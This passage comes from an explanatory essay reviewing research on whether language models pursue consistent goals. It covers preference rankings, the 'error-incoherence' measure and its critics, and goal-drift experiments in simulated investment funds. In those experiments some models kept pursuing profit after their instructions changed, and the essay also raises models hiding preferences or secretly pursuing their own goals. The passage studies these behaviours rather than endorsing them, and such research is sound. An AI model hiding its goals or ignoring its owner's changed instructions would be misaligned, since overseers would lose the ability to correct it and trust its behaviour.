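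The forced answers still weren't random, because random answers wouldn't have produced a ranking. GPT-4o does seem to favour some countries when it has no other option. But a maximiser that valued a life in Japan ten times as highly would have no reason to call the choice a tie, unless it was hiding its preference or had a separate reason to give the neutral answer. Developers may also have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, in which case the neutral answer might be no better a guide to its behaviour than the forced one.

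"No preference" is also ambiguous, because it could mean exact indifference or one of Thornley's preferential gaps, which a maximiser can't have. A forced choice hides the difference, because none of the available answers means that the model hasn't ranked the two options.

Khan and colleagues found that other changes of format mattered too. They asked five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between countries. They also asked the models to judge pairs of job-application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the rating scale, the role the model played, whether it compared the letters directly, and whether it had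 to give its reasons first. Each change shifted the results by a statistically significant amount on at least three of the six cultural dimensions.

Mazeika and colleagues had also tested wording and got much more stable results. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings, spelling mistakes, different labels for the options, and long passages of unrelated programming material. Both findings can be right, because most pairs drawn from the 500 outcomes are very different, and a model can reliably prefer curing a child to owning a kayak however someone phrases the question. Its preference between lives in two countries, or between two similar letters, may be much weaker and easier to change.

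A comment below *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that letting models reason before they answered brought their exchange rates much closer to 1. He suggested that the original rates might reflect something like snap judgements, and the later ones more considered values. If so, predicting what an agent will do requires knowing which set of values it will act on, and an agent at work usually reasons before it acts.

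### The same mistake every time, or a different one

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. If a model makes the same mistake on every attempt, it might be pursuing the wrong goal. If it makes a different mistake each time, it is less likely to be pursuing any goal consistently. They separated these possibilities with a standard formula from statistics:

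error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much its results differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes have no common direction.

The measure is easiest to understand with numbers. Suppose that four systems are supposed to set a room to 68 degrees, and each makes several attempts:

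| Temperatures set | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 every time | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 64 and 72 equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 70 and 74 equally often | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 67.9 and 68.1 equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, responded to questions about AI safety, and repaired software in SWE-bench. They usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

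In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could have caused this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still had noticeably higher error-incoherence.

The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue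 it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues inferred that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They made an important exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing. As a model improves, it should get closer to the objective its developers trained it on, so if that objective is wrong, the remaining error will be mostly bias.

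Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance. Averaging 16 attempts cuts the variance to one-sixteenth without changing the bias. A company can average forecasts this way, but averaging can't correct an action that can't be undone, such as sending a payment to the wrong person.

#### Criticisms of the measure

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objected that this technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent, while a model whose errors are tiny but random counts as very incoherent. RobertM saw no reason to find the second kind of result reassuring. The system in the last row of the table is an example, since it achieves its objective almost perfectly and still gets the highest possible incoherence score.

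In replies below the post, Hägele and colleagues accepted that their use of "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence. They changed the paper's term to "error-incoherence" and revised the accompanying blog post. But they defended the main argument. They thought that a model whose wrong behaviour varied between attempts would be less dangerous than one that kept pursuing the same wrong outcome, and that measured trends were a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

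They also said that a system secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve something its developers didn't want. But they measured bias only in the task's result, and a system might pursue its own goal consistently without biasing that result. For example, a bored pupil who wants to leave a test early might guess different answers each time he takes it. His errors would be nearly all variance, even though he was consistently trying to leave early.

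*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* gives a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied mistakes because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Splitting the attempts at each question into two halves doesn't rule this out.

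The finding about length is therefore a solid description of how these models failed, but its cause is uncertain. The score measures only how consistent a model's failures are across repeated attempts. A model could go about its successful attempts in the same determined way every time without affecting the score.

### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how steadily language models pursue a goal within a single long task by having them manage investments in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each model a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails from colleagues then pushed it towards the other goal, without ordering it to change.

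Arike and colleagues' main measure of *goal drift* compares a model's investments with and without this pressure. A model that puts 80% of its budget into the right companies without pressure and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 20 runs of each set-up.

All four models drifted when the goal was stated simply. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models drifted furthest from profit, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both above 0.9. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had preferences of their own or the messages in the profit version were simply more persuasive. If a model did prefer lower emissions, its apparent drift from instructions might be steady pursuit of a different goal. Telling the models that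 the stated goal was their only one greatly reduced the drift.

In another version, the models were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 simulated quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling their old investments than at choosing new ones.

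Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, so the length of the text doesn't seem to have been the main cause. When they kept the messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

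#### Newer models, and habits they inherit

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, usually with ten runs of each. Under the original kind of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift from the profit goal over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. Some of this steadiness probably came from the instructions, which were more explicit than the strongest version Arike and colleagues had used.

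Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over the fund after GPT-4o mini had managed it for the first 30 quarters and drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a harder version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so every time. Most of the other models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept old investments they should have sold.

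A maximiser that cared only about profit wouldn't keep bad investments just because its predecessor had bought them. These models were steady in one setting and easily influenced in another, which fits Carlsmith's messy picture better than the clean one. Menon and colleagues also ran a version set in a hospital emergency room, where they asked models to prioritise insured patients. They report that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting, so models that are steady in the stock market version may not be steady elsewhere.

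In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This doesn't show that the models had made profit their own goal and were defending it, because they might not have noticed the change or might have kept copying their earlier trades. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched to the new goal, so better reasoning made it more responsive to its instructions rather than more attached to its old goal.

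These experiments measure how steadily a model pursues a goal someone has given it. A buyer who wants the job done will want high scores, but Menon and colleagues point out that a system which resists every influence on its goal might also be hard to correct. Most customers want an agent that ignores a persuasive email but obeys a new instruction from its owner, such as the traveller's decision to go to Porto instead of Lisbon.

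### What training is likely to change

None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, so their findings may not apply to those models. Bias and variance both cause failures, and Hägele and colleagues say that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error without deliberately favouring either part. They also expect smarter models to act more like optimisers of whatever their developers trained them to achieve. Random mistakes by today's models therefore don't show that later ones will lack a consistent aim.

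The orderly rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found also don't show that training is producing maximisers. Much of what buyers want from a more capable system is a better engine, in Carlsmith's sense, that can pursue whatever goal they give it. A company can improve the engine for years while its customers keep choosing the goals. Whether training also gives the system a lasting goal of its own depends on what developers reward. A test that gives the model a goal in its instructions can easily miss one that it already has.
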